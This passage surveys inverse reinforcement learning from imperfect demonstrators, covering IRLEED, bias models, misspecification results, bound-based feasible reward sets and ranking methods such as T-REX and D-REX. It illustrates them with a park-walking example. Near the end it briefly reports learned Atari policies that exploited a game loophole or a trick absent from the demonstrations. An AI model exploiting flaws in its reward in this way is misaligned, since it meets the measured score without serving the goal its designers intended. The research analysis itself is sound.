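Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator two kinds of error. In the simplest version of their method, IRLEED, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, with a list of weights θ. Demonstrator i acts as if the weights were θ + ε_i, and her choices have precision β_i:

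P(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q(s, a)), with Q calculated from θ + ε_i

Q here is the version from the maximum-causal-entropy model. A walker who thinks that stepping on the grass does little damage has a large ε_i, however steadily she acts on that belief. A distracted walker has a low β_i. The learner knows who gave each demonstration and estimates everything together:

1. It starts with guesses for θ and for every ε_i and β_i.
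2. It works out the policy that these guesses predict for each demonstrator.
3. It calculates the discounted feature totals that each policy would produce, by simulation if necessary, and subtracts them from the totals in that person's demonstrations. The result is a list of gaps, Δ_i.
4. It moves θ in the direction Σ β_iΔ_i, each ε_i in the direction β_iΔ_i, and each β_i by an amount proportional to (θ + ε_i) · Δ_i.
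5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

For one round in the park example, suppose the learner starts with a weight of −1 for grass, no deviation and a β of 1. It then expects the walker to slip in 29% of her walks, which gives a discounted total of 0.26 grass steps per walk. Her real total is 0.18, so Δ is −0.08. The update to θ makes the grass weight more negative. The update to β is (−1) × (−0.08) = +0.08, so the learner also raises its estimate of her precision. In step 4, the factor β_i gives precise demonstrators more influence over the shared reward.

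The same gap changes all three estimates, and many combinations of them fit equally well. For example, adding a vector to θ and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves all the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights are among the best-fitting solutions, but not that they are the only solution. The learner could even set the shared reward to zero and give everyone a private one. To discourage this, the practical version of the method penalises large deviations. The penalty can't remove a bias that all the demonstrators share, so if every walker underrates the damage to the grass, the learner will too.

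The first experiment used a gridworld, a small map of squares, with five simulated demonstrators for each of 121 combinations of accuracy and precision. IRLEED earned 30.3% more reward on average than standard maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert. The advantage was largest when demonstrators acted precisely on a wrong idea of the reward, because standard IRL matches their average behaviour and so copies their bias.

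The next tests used two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The table gives the learned policy's score divided by the best demonstrator's score, for IRLEED and for IQ, the existing algorithm that these versions of IRLEED build on.

| Demonstrators | Task | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise and inaccurate | Pole | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Imprecise and inaccurate | Lander | 0.68 | 1.28 |
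| Precise but inaccurate | Pole | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Precise but inaccurate | Lander | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The best of the imprecise and inaccurate pole balancers scored only 260, compared with 500 for the best in the clean data set, which left plenty of room for improvement. With the clean data, the two methods performed almost equally well.

These results are favourable partly because the simulated demonstrators erred in nearly the way IRLEED assumes. A test on Atari games gave less clear results. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined a trained program's games with recordings of skilled human players. The people scored higher than the program, but their recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and sampling rates, so the "expertise" that IRLEED estimated probably had more to do with the recordings than with the players. In Space Invaders, adding the human games raised IRLEED's score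 from 768 to 910, while IQ stayed at about 755. Both scores were well below the program's own average of 1,285.

In the last experiment, a simulated hopping robot learned from one good, one mediocre and one very poor demonstrator. IRLEED beat IQ when both learned from all three, but did worse than when it learned from the good demonstrator alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the gridworld, and the other experiments show only performance on the demonstrated task. The paper gives no guarantee that IRLEED recovers better rewards than standard IRL.

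### Modelling a specific bias

A person can also go wrong in a consistent direction. Skalse and Abate note that behavioural research suggests people discount the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently, whereas most IRL methods assume a constant rate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model many such biases as changes to one planning rule. A rational planner can find the value of each state by repeating this update until the numbers stop changing:

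V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of the rule and has a parameter for its strength.

| Bias | Change to the planning rule |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The likeliest outcomes seem even likelier than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
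| Distorted gains and losses | Large rewards count for less than their full size, and losses have their own weight |
| Attention to peaks | The best moment on the route matters, rather than the total |
| Myopic discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | The planner repeats the update only h times, so later rewards don't count |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting is steep for the near future and gentle for the far future |

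A learner can treat the strength of the bias as another unknown and update its beliefs about the strength and the reward together. The assumed bias can change the conclusion considerably. Suppose a walker with γ = 0.9 crosses the grass at a fork where the pavement route is one step longer. A learner that assumes the walker knows the map infers that grass costs her at most 0.9. But if she wrongly believes that the pavement route is three steps longer, her choice shows only that the cost is at most 2.44, so the true cost could be 2.

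### Errors that reveal more than perfect behaviour

Information theory can measure how much more a noisy demonstrator reveals than a perfect one. The mutual information between reward and behaviour is the learner's uncertainty about the reward beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains on average once it knows the behaviour:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

Measured in bits, the entropy H is 1 for two equally likely possibilities and 0 for a certainty.

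Suppose the grass at the original fork is equally likely to be slightly muddy, with a reward of −0.5, or newly sown, with a reward of −2. An expert takes the pavement in both cases, so watching her never reveals which it is. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 steps on muddy grass 39% of the time and on newly sown grass 14% of the time. A learner that knows this walker's exact policy can tell the two apart, so the mutual information between the policy and the reward is one bit. A single walk provides about 0.06 bits, so if the grass is newly sown, the learner needs about 20 walks to reach 95% confidence.

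The difference matters in the far corner of the park, where crossing the grass saves a step. If the grass is muddy, the robot should take the shortcut, which is worth 7.65 compared with 7.29 for the pavement. If the grass is newly sown, the robot should go round it.

Chan and colleagues prove the general version with a single state and two actions. One action always earns 0 and the other always earns θ, a whole number from 1 to N. A rational person always takes the second action, so her choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for each θ, so her policy identifies the reward completely.

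Chan and colleagues also tested the effect with simulated people, first in 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner knew the exact bias and its strength, and they measured how much probability it gave to the true reward. After 30 observed actions, every bias except distorted gains and losses had at least one strength that made the learner more accurate than a rational demonstrator did. Moderate optimism worked best. But many other bias strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

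The second environment was a slippery five-by-five grid with holes and two rewards. A rational person always walks round a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans just five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so a learner can infer its value from her behavior.

In the third environment, a simulated driver merged into a lane, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on maintaining speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 units out of a possible 1.386). Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when their weight on speed was high enough, and the learner gained 0.696 units. A second inference method also came much closer to the true weights with short-sighted drivers,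 but this is weaker evidence because the method started its search at the true weights.

An informative demonstrator can therefore be a bad example to copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act irrationally, for example myopically, when they demonstrate something to a robot. They would then be teaching deliberately, whereas an ordinary biased demonstrator informs the learner by accident, and only if the learner models the bias well.

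### What a misread slip costs

The suboptimal walker steps on forbidden grass in 20% of her walks. If the learner assumes that she never slips, it gives a step on forbidden grass a probability of zero. Her first slip therefore makes the learner certain that the grass is permitted, even after a hundred walks on the pavement. Later walks can't correct this error, because Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of zero. The chance that the learner has made the error is 20% after one walk, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

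A learner that allows for slips but greatly underestimates how often they happen makes the same mistake more slowly. In the table, the grass is forbidden and the learner is still choosing between rewards of 0 and −2.

| Slip rate the learner assumes | Average change per walk in the log odds of "forbidden" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.10 | Correct, with 95% confidence after about 29 walks |
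| 20% (the true rate) | +0.19 | Correct, with 95% confidence after about 15 walks |
| 0.45% (β = 3) | −0.39 | Wrong, with 95% confidence after about 8 walks |
| 0% | No finite average | Wrong and certain after the first slip |

The sign changes at an assumed slip rate of about 3.6%. Below that rate, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Assuming too high a rate slows the learner here but doesn't mislead it.

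A robot that assumes the demonstrator never slips can even do worse than one that hasn't watched at all. In the far corner, a robot that hasn't watched and gives even odds to the grass being permitted or forbidden goes around it, with an average regret of 0.41. A robot that has watched ten walks and assumes no slips has an average regret of 0.44. It usually infers the rule correctly when the grass is permitted, but it crosses forbidden grass 89% of the time.

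Chan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. When the simulated person was biased and the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the learner's inferences were sometimes worse than its prior. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a better one further away. The learner takes this as evidence that the further reward isn't much better. Assuming the wrong kind of person harmed inference far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

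However, a rough model of the demonstrator's bias was often good enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. A learner that confused the two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short horizon, also did better than the Boltzmann learner.

### Which wrong models a learner can tolerate

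Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, assuming the learner has unlimited data. The learner assumes that the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour through a function f, but the true function is g. The learner observes g(R), where R is the true reward, and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The learner tolerates the error in its model if R′ is always equivalent to R.

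For this to hold, f must be good enough when it is correct, so that any two rewards for which it predicts the same behavior are equivalent. The demonstrator must also never do anything that f rules out altogether. Given the first condition, Skalse and Abate prove that f tolerates g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that turns each reward into an equivalent one. The demonstrator may therefore differ from the model only by acting as the model predicts for an equivalent reward.

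"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model | The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the demonstrator … | It ranks all policies correctly if the demonstrator … |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Fits the model exactly and uses every optimal action | No guarantee, even if the model is correct |
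| Boltzmann | Takes every action sometimes, and takes the optimal actions most often | Is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Acts as the model would under a reward with the same optimal policies | Fits the model with any entropy weight α |

The Boltzmann model thus tolerates errors much better than the optimality model. Almost any noise is acceptable as long as the best action is still the most common one. A walker with a different β at every junction still takes the best route most often, so a learner that assumes a single β finds the right optimal policies. But a consistent bias can change which action is most common. A short-sighted person, for example, may take the wrong route most of the time, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

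A wrong β appears harmless in the table, unlike in the walks above, because the theorem lets the learner choose any reward function. If the learner assumes β = 3 for a walker whose β is 0.77, it infers rewards about a quarter of their true size, including the reward at the gate, so every trade-off stays the same. If the learner instead knows that the reward at the gate is 1, only the penalty for grass shrinks, from 2 to 0.51. In the far corner, the robot then values the shortcut at 7.64 and crosses forbidden grass. Fixing part of the reward in advance helps a learner estimate β, but it makes a wrong β dangerous.

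### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

A learner also has to know the demonstrator's discount factor and how she believes the environment works. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about either. They initially expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a similar reward, but a year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it does not always do so.

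On a 0-to-1 scale of distance between reward functions, a distance of 1 means opposite rankings, and most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the real one, the learner is not guaranteed to get closer than 0.5 to the true reward. The same is true of any error in the dynamics. The discount result applies to every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, and the dynamics result applies to every model whose predictions stay the same when reward is redistributed between an action's outcomes. Both results apply to all three standard models.

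In the kiosk example, the learner can infer a reward whose large potentials cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, although the walker's discount factor is 0.89. The comparison evaluates both reward functions at the same discount factor. If the robot keeps using the wrong discount factor in the same environment, a Boltzmann learner's errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel. The inferred reward reproduces the differences in Q that guided the walker, so the robot chooses the actions that are best for her. If someone later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred reward, the errors no longer cancel and the robot may choose worse actions.

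Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from watching a limited number of walks. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a small error in the reward when the error in behaviour is small. For example, with β = 1, a walker uses the grass 49.8% of the time if its reward is −0.01 and 50.2% if it is +0.01, so a tiny error in measuring her behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If this is the only choice she faces, the two rewards are as far apart as possible on the scale, which measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. But acting on the wrong reward loses only 0.009, so some of these failures are less serious in practice than they look.

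Knowledge about the reward can again rule out the worst cases. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate warn that such a restriction is useful only if the true reward satisfies it. They still recommend using IRL cautiously to find out what someone wants, and checking the learned reward carefully. That seems reasonable, since estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

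### Learning the bias from data

If a wrong bias model does so much damage, the learner could try to learn the demonstrator's bias instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by using a neural network as a model of the demonstrator's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts a policy. Because it is differentiable, the learner can adjust either the planner or the reward by gradient descent to better fit the demonstrations.

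Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result shows that a person's rewards and way of planning cannot both be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they try two ways of supplying the other assumptions needed. Their first algorithm is given the rewards for some tasks. It learns a model of the person's planning from those tasks, then holds that model fixed while it infers the rewards in new tasks. The second algorithm is given no rewards. It first trains the planning model to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

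They tested both on random grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator: an optimal one, five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence about where a move will lead, and a noisy version of each of these six. Each score is the reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the learner does | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
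|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the network to plan optimally, then holds it fixed | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Trains the network on Boltzmann behaviour, then holds it fixed | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Uses an exact near-optimal planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

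Learning the demonstrator's bias worked better on average than assuming optimality or Boltzmann noise. The second algorithm depended on the assumption that people are close to optimal, and it scored only 2.6% without its initial training. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network plans imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner earned about ten percentage points more than either learning method, and they judge that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

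The paper's own results support that judgement only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones when a demonstrator was biased but consistent. But it failed badly with several noisy demonstrators, and its overall average was well below those of both learning methods. A learner that doesn't know what kind of demonstrator it has would have been safer with the less precise but more flexible learned planner.

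The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations per condition, and the first algorithm needed known rewards for 7,000 of them, far more than most people could provide. No real people took part. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption of a constant planner is strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. Correcting for a bias measured in one task may then be wrong in the next.

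## Learning from imperfect demonstrators through performance bounds and rankings

A learner can use a limit on how far a demonstrator falls short, or a judgement that one demonstration is better than another, without knowing how the demonstrator goes wrong. Each kind of information rules out some reward functions. For example, a racing team may be unable to explain a young driver's mistakes but still know roughly how far he is behind the champion and which of his two laps was better.

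### One expert and several weaker demonstrators

Racing drivers are the example that Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use to introduce their problem. The learner watches one optimal expert and several weaker demonstrators. For each weaker demonstrator i, it knows a number ξᵢ that her suboptimality gap never exceeds. A reward function is feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal and if, in every state s,

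V_expert(s) − V_i(s) ≤ ξᵢ

At the original fork in the park, an expert who always takes the pavement shows only that grass is no better. Suppose the learner also watches the suboptimal walker, who steps on forbidden grass in 20% of her walks, and knows the rewards of the pavement and the gate. If a step on the grass carries a penalty of c, each slip loses 0.9c, so her average loss is 0.18c. If the learner knows that her average loss is at most 0.5, then c can be at most 2.78. Her walks provide this upper limit because she often steps on the grass and still does fairly well, so the penalty can't be very large.

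In general, let ζ be the amount by which an action is worse than the expert's choice. If a demonstrator takes that action with probability p, and visits the state n times (with later visits discounted), then

ζ ≤ ξ / (n × p)

Here n is 1 and p is 0.2, so ζ is at most 2.5, which is 0.9 × 2.78. The formula also implies that a weaker demonstrator adds nothing if she behaves exactly like the expert, because she then takes no action whose ζ is in question. She also adds nothing if her bound is as large as the largest possible gap, because every reward then satisfies it. The most useful demonstrator performs nearly as well as the expert but takes different actions.

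This information costs extra data. Poiani and colleagues calculate how many samples any algorithm needs, in the worst case, to estimate the feasible reward set to within an error ε. With S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the number is at least proportional to

SA × (log(1/δ) + S) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

This is what learning from the expert alone requires, so adding weaker demonstrators never makes the estimate cheaper. When the bounds are small, there is a further minimum proportional to

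q² × S × log(1/δ) / (ε² × p_min)

where p_min is the smallest probability with which the weaker demonstrators take their actions, and q is the largest bound divided by p_min. Rare actions are expensive because the limit on ζ involves dividing by p. If the learner measures a slip rate of 20% as 19%, the limit rises from 2.5 to 2.63. For a walker with a slip rate of 2% and a bound of 0.05, the limit is also 2.5, but the same error of one percentage point doubles it.

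Poiani and colleagues prove that when q is at most 1, a simple algorithm that collects equally many samples for every state and action needs no more data than these minimums, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But their learner can request a sample in any state, and each request returns an action from every demonstrator. People rarely give demonstrations this way, and the paper leaves practical algorithms to later work.

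### When nobody is optimal

Kim and colleagues remove the expert. They have K demonstrators with occupancies d₁ to d_K, and each has a bound ε_k on her gap. Demonstrator k restricts the reward function r by

max over d of r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

The feasible reward set contains the reward functions that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator k. The linear test for a single expert still works if each demonstrator's bound is used as the permitted gap.

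Suppose each walk consists of one choice among three routes, over pavement, grass or a flower bed. The three rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, following Kim and colleagues' convention, and the pavement's true reward is 1. Walker A splits her walks equally between the pavement and the grass, and walker B between the pavement and the flower bed. Each walker's average reward is therefore 0.5 below the best possible, and the learner knows the size of this gap. The last column of the table gives the largest amount by which the pavement's reward could still fall short of the best route's.

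| Demonstrators | Worst remaining reward (pavement, grass, flowers) | Possible shortfall of the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A and B, if each takes the pavement 80% of the time and has a bound of 0.2 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.25 |

Walker A alone can't show that grass is worthless, because her gap would also be 0.5 if the grass had all the reward. Walker B's gap under that reward function would be 1, so her bound excludes it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the set of remaining reward functions exactly when at least one of them would give her a larger gap than her bound allows.

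They also prove two conditions under which the set closes in on the rewards that make truly optimal behaviour, d*, optimal. One depends on how close the demonstrators come to d*. The possible shortfall of d* is at most

min of ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where (d, ε) can be any weighted average of the demonstrators and their bounds, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in occupancy. An equal mixture of the two better walkers uses the pavement 80% of the time and each of the other routes 10%. The differences add up to 0.4, and with the bound of 0.2 the limit is 0.6, compared with an actual figure of 0.25.

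The other condition requires coverage instead of closeness. Take a wrong reward function r̃ and a reward function r′ under which d* is optimal. Demonstrator k's gap under r̃ is at least the sum of three amounts:

1. the shortfall of d* under r̃;
2. the change in the lead of d* over demonstrator k when r̃ replaces r′;
3. demonstrator k's gap under r′.

If the shortfall of d* is more than δ, its lead doesn't shrink, and demonstrator k's gap under r′ is within δ of her bound, then the sum is more than ε_k and her bound excludes r̃. If every seriously wrong reward function is excluded by at least one demonstrator's bound, the shortfall of d* can't exceed δ, even if all the demonstrators perform badly. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. However, the bounds have to be nearly exact, since a loose bound may not exclude a wrong reward function.

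Many reward functions usually remain, including the constant one. From these, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the average demonstrator outperforms a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random, by the largest margin.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid in which a traveller has to reach one corner. The grid contains 20 portals that move the traveller to another square, and an optimal traveller knows what to do at each one. In one version, each demonstrator knows a single portal and otherwise walks as if there were none. In the other, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

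| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improves when each demonstrator knows one portal, because it fits a reward function that makes all the recorded behaviour probable, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. Kim and colleagues also prove that enough poor demonstrators can outweigh a nearly optimal one in this way. Under the feasible-set method, a poor demonstrator with a suitably loose bound rules out no reward functions and so does not weaken the good demonstrator's constraint.

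The comparison put maximum-entropy IRL at some disadvantage because it used the same fixed rationality parameter, β = 1, for every demonstrator. The result therefore doesn't show how well a method that estimates each person's expertise would have done. The score also evaluates the correct behaviour under the learned reward, whereas regret evaluates the learned behaviour under the correct reward.

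A second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that each required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one tool and made a dummy call whenever they needed another. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score responses and counted how often it scored a correct response above one with at most one wrong call. With the feasible-set method, it did so in 70.2% of comparisons on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. With maximum-entropy IRL, it did so in 32.3%, which is worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get. This is evidence that the method can work with a neural network, although the test measured only the scores and not the behavior of a model trained on them.

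### What a bound set too low excludes

All these guarantees assume the bounds are valid, meaning they don't exclude the true reward. The suboptimal walker in the park has a true gap of 0.36. The table shows what the learner would conclude from different bounds, and what the robot in the far corner would then do. The robot should cross the grass there only if the cost is below 0.9.

| Bound on her gap | Remaining costs of grass | What the robot does |
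|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 2.78 | Depends on which cost it chooses |
| 0.36 (her true gap) | 0 to 2 | Depends on which cost it chooses |
| 0.2 | 0 to 1.11 | Depends on which cost it chooses, but the true cost of 2 is excluded |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.83 | Crosses forbidden grass and loses 0.99 on every trip |

A learner that overestimates a walker's skill underestimates the harm in her slips. Valid bounds for other walkers can't correct this error, because they can only remove more candidate rewards. The learner may not detect the error either, because the constant reward satisfies any set of bounds, even mistaken ones, so the feasible set is never empty.

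In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues set every bound to 0.1. They suggest that users who don't know the bounds start with generous ones and tighten them gradually while checking performance on separate data. This is sensible, but it assumes that performance can be measured, and the gap is defined by the true reward, which the learner must infer. For example, a racing team can calculate the gap from lap times only if lap times are all the driver cares about.

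If the bound is right, though, the learner doesn't need to know why a demonstrator fell short. At the fork where the grass route is one step longer, the teacher crosses permitted grass and gives up 0.81. A learner that knows she never gives up more than 0.81 can correctly conclude that grass carries no penalty, even if it doesn't know she is teaching, because any penalty would have made her give up more.

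### Learning from ranked demonstrations

If a ranking places demonstration A above B, then r · (d_A − d_B) must be positive. This excludes the constant reward, which no bound on a gap can do. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest adding comparisons to their bounds when someone can provide them.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced an algorithm called T-REX that learns from rankings alone. It takes a list of demonstrations ordered from worst to best and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state. The network's rewards along a demonstration add up to a score, J, and the model's probability that demonstration j is better than i is

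P(j better than i) = exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

Training adjusts the network to make the given rankings as probable as possible. To get more training examples from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares short clips from them. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. The formula for the probability of a ranking has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, but it describes the person who ranks the demonstrations. T-REX makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chose her actions, and doesn't need those actions as input.

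A learner of this kind can outperform everyone it has watched. If slower walks rank below faster ones, the learned reward may favour speed, and the robot can go faster than the fastest walker. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees an improvement when the reward is a weighted sum of features:

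demonstrators' average gap > e_policy + 2 × e_reward / (1 − γ)

Here e_reward is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and e_policy is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature totals and those of an optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 requires a gap of more than 1. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrators are worse, since they leave more room for improvement. Checking it requires knowing the true reward, so the condition is more useful for explaining why a method succeeded than for predicting whether it will.

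The same paper proves that a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than watching an optimal policy does. If each comparison were a random cut through the space of possible rewards, seven comparisons would remove 99% of that space. Real comparisons aren't random, though, and comparing two demonstrations that differ only in speed gives no information about how grass affects the reward.

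### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid it. Their second algorithm, D-REX, produces its own rankings in four steps:

1. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator.
2. It runs the copy with different amounts of noise, replacing some of its actions with random ones.
3. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. It gives these rankings to T-REX.

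The table compares T-REX and D-REX on Atari video games with the best demonstration they received. The demonstrators were partly trained programs. T-REX received true rankings, while D-REX received none.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
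| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. These were striking results in 2019, when most IRL methods couldn't do much better than their demonstrators. But both papers report the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires the true score, which a real learner wouldn't have.

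High scores didn't always mean the algorithm had found the right reward. In Q*bert, the reward learned by T-REX predicted the true score poorly, and the policy succeeded with a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long, close games.

T-REX worked despite some ranking mistakes, including about 15% of demonstration pairs being in the wrong order on a simulated hopping robot. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they got between 63% and 88% of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

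D-REX depends on noise making behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues found that it nearly always did in their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. It could fail when the demonstrator has a consistent bias. Suppose a walker does well in most of the park but always crosses forbidden grass at one fork. A random choice there would keep her off the grass half the time, so noise would improve her behaviour at that fork. Grass would then appear most often in the runs D-REX ranks highest, and D-REX could learn that she likes it.

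### A ranking that leads to the wrong reward

Kim and colleagues constructed a case in which correct comparisons mislead T-REX. It works with the three routes from before, where only the pavement has value. An expert always takes the pavement, two middling walkers take it once in 50 walks and otherwise cross the grass, and a poor walker always tramples the flowers. (One in 50 is one frequency that satisfies the conditions of their proof.) The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other walkers above the poor one.

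The model gives these three judgements a joint probability of 0.19 if the pavement has all the reward and 0.26 if the grass does. Two of the three comparisons favour people who mostly walk on grass, so T-REX gives the grass a reward of 1 and the pavement a reward of 0. The feasible-set method avoids this mistake because it has a bound of zero for the expert, which means she is optimal.

The example includes no comparison between the expert and the middling walkers. If the learner is also told that the expert is better than each of them, the pavement reward becomes five times as probable as the grass reward and the best fit overall. T-REX normally receives a complete ranking, so the counterexample is stronger evidence of a problem with missing comparisons than with the algorithm as originally used. But comparisons are likely to be missing in practice, because people with different specialities,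 like the travellers who each know one portal, may be impossible to rank.

### What a demonstrator reveals while she is still learning

Sometimes the order of the demonstrations can serve as a ranking, so nobody has to rank them by hand. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on recordings of a program in training, ranked only by which came earlier. On most of the simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as with true rankings. This approach assumes that the demonstrator improves with practice, which would be wrong for one who gets tired.

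The size of each improvement can be more informative than its direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) studies a problem that Jacq and colleagues named "Learning from a Learner". An observer sees the successive policies of someone learning a task and looks for a reward function that explains each change.

Suppose a walker at the original fork starts by crossing the grass half the time. After each round of practice, she adjusts the log odds of crossing in proportion to how quickly the change would raise her expected reward. With a step size of 1, she crosses 39% of the time after one round if the penalty for grass is 2, and 47% if it is 0.5. Once she is an expert, this difference is no longer visible. An observer has to know her step size to measure the penalty, because a fast learner with a weak dislike of grass changes in the same way as a slow learner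 with a strong one.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) likewise reports that a learning demonstrator's behaviour can distinguish between rewards that a fixed policy can't. It gives the example of someone who doesn't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. Assuming that such a person's behaviour is fixed made inference worse. Modelling the demonstrator as learning was enough in most cases, even with the wrong learning parameters.

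How much an observer can recover depends on the kind of learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) first considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero over time. If the learner faces the same choice at every step, the observer can assume that her latest action is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most the learner's plus 1, so its average loss also shrinks towards zero. But no method guarantees that the observer will learn the full reward function. For example, a walker who happens to start on the best route and stays on it is a no-regret learner, but she reveals no more than an expert would.

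The same paper also considers a demonstrator who makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimate of the reward, which becomes accurate over time. The observer can recover the whole reward function if it knows β and the sum of the rewards. It counts how often she takes each action and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Her early mistakes distort the frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as the observer sees more actions. Suppose a walker with β = 1 believes for ten walks that grass carries no penalty and then learns that the penalty is 2. If her walks match the expected frequencies, the observer estimates the penalty at 1.70 after 100 walks and 1.97 after 1,000.

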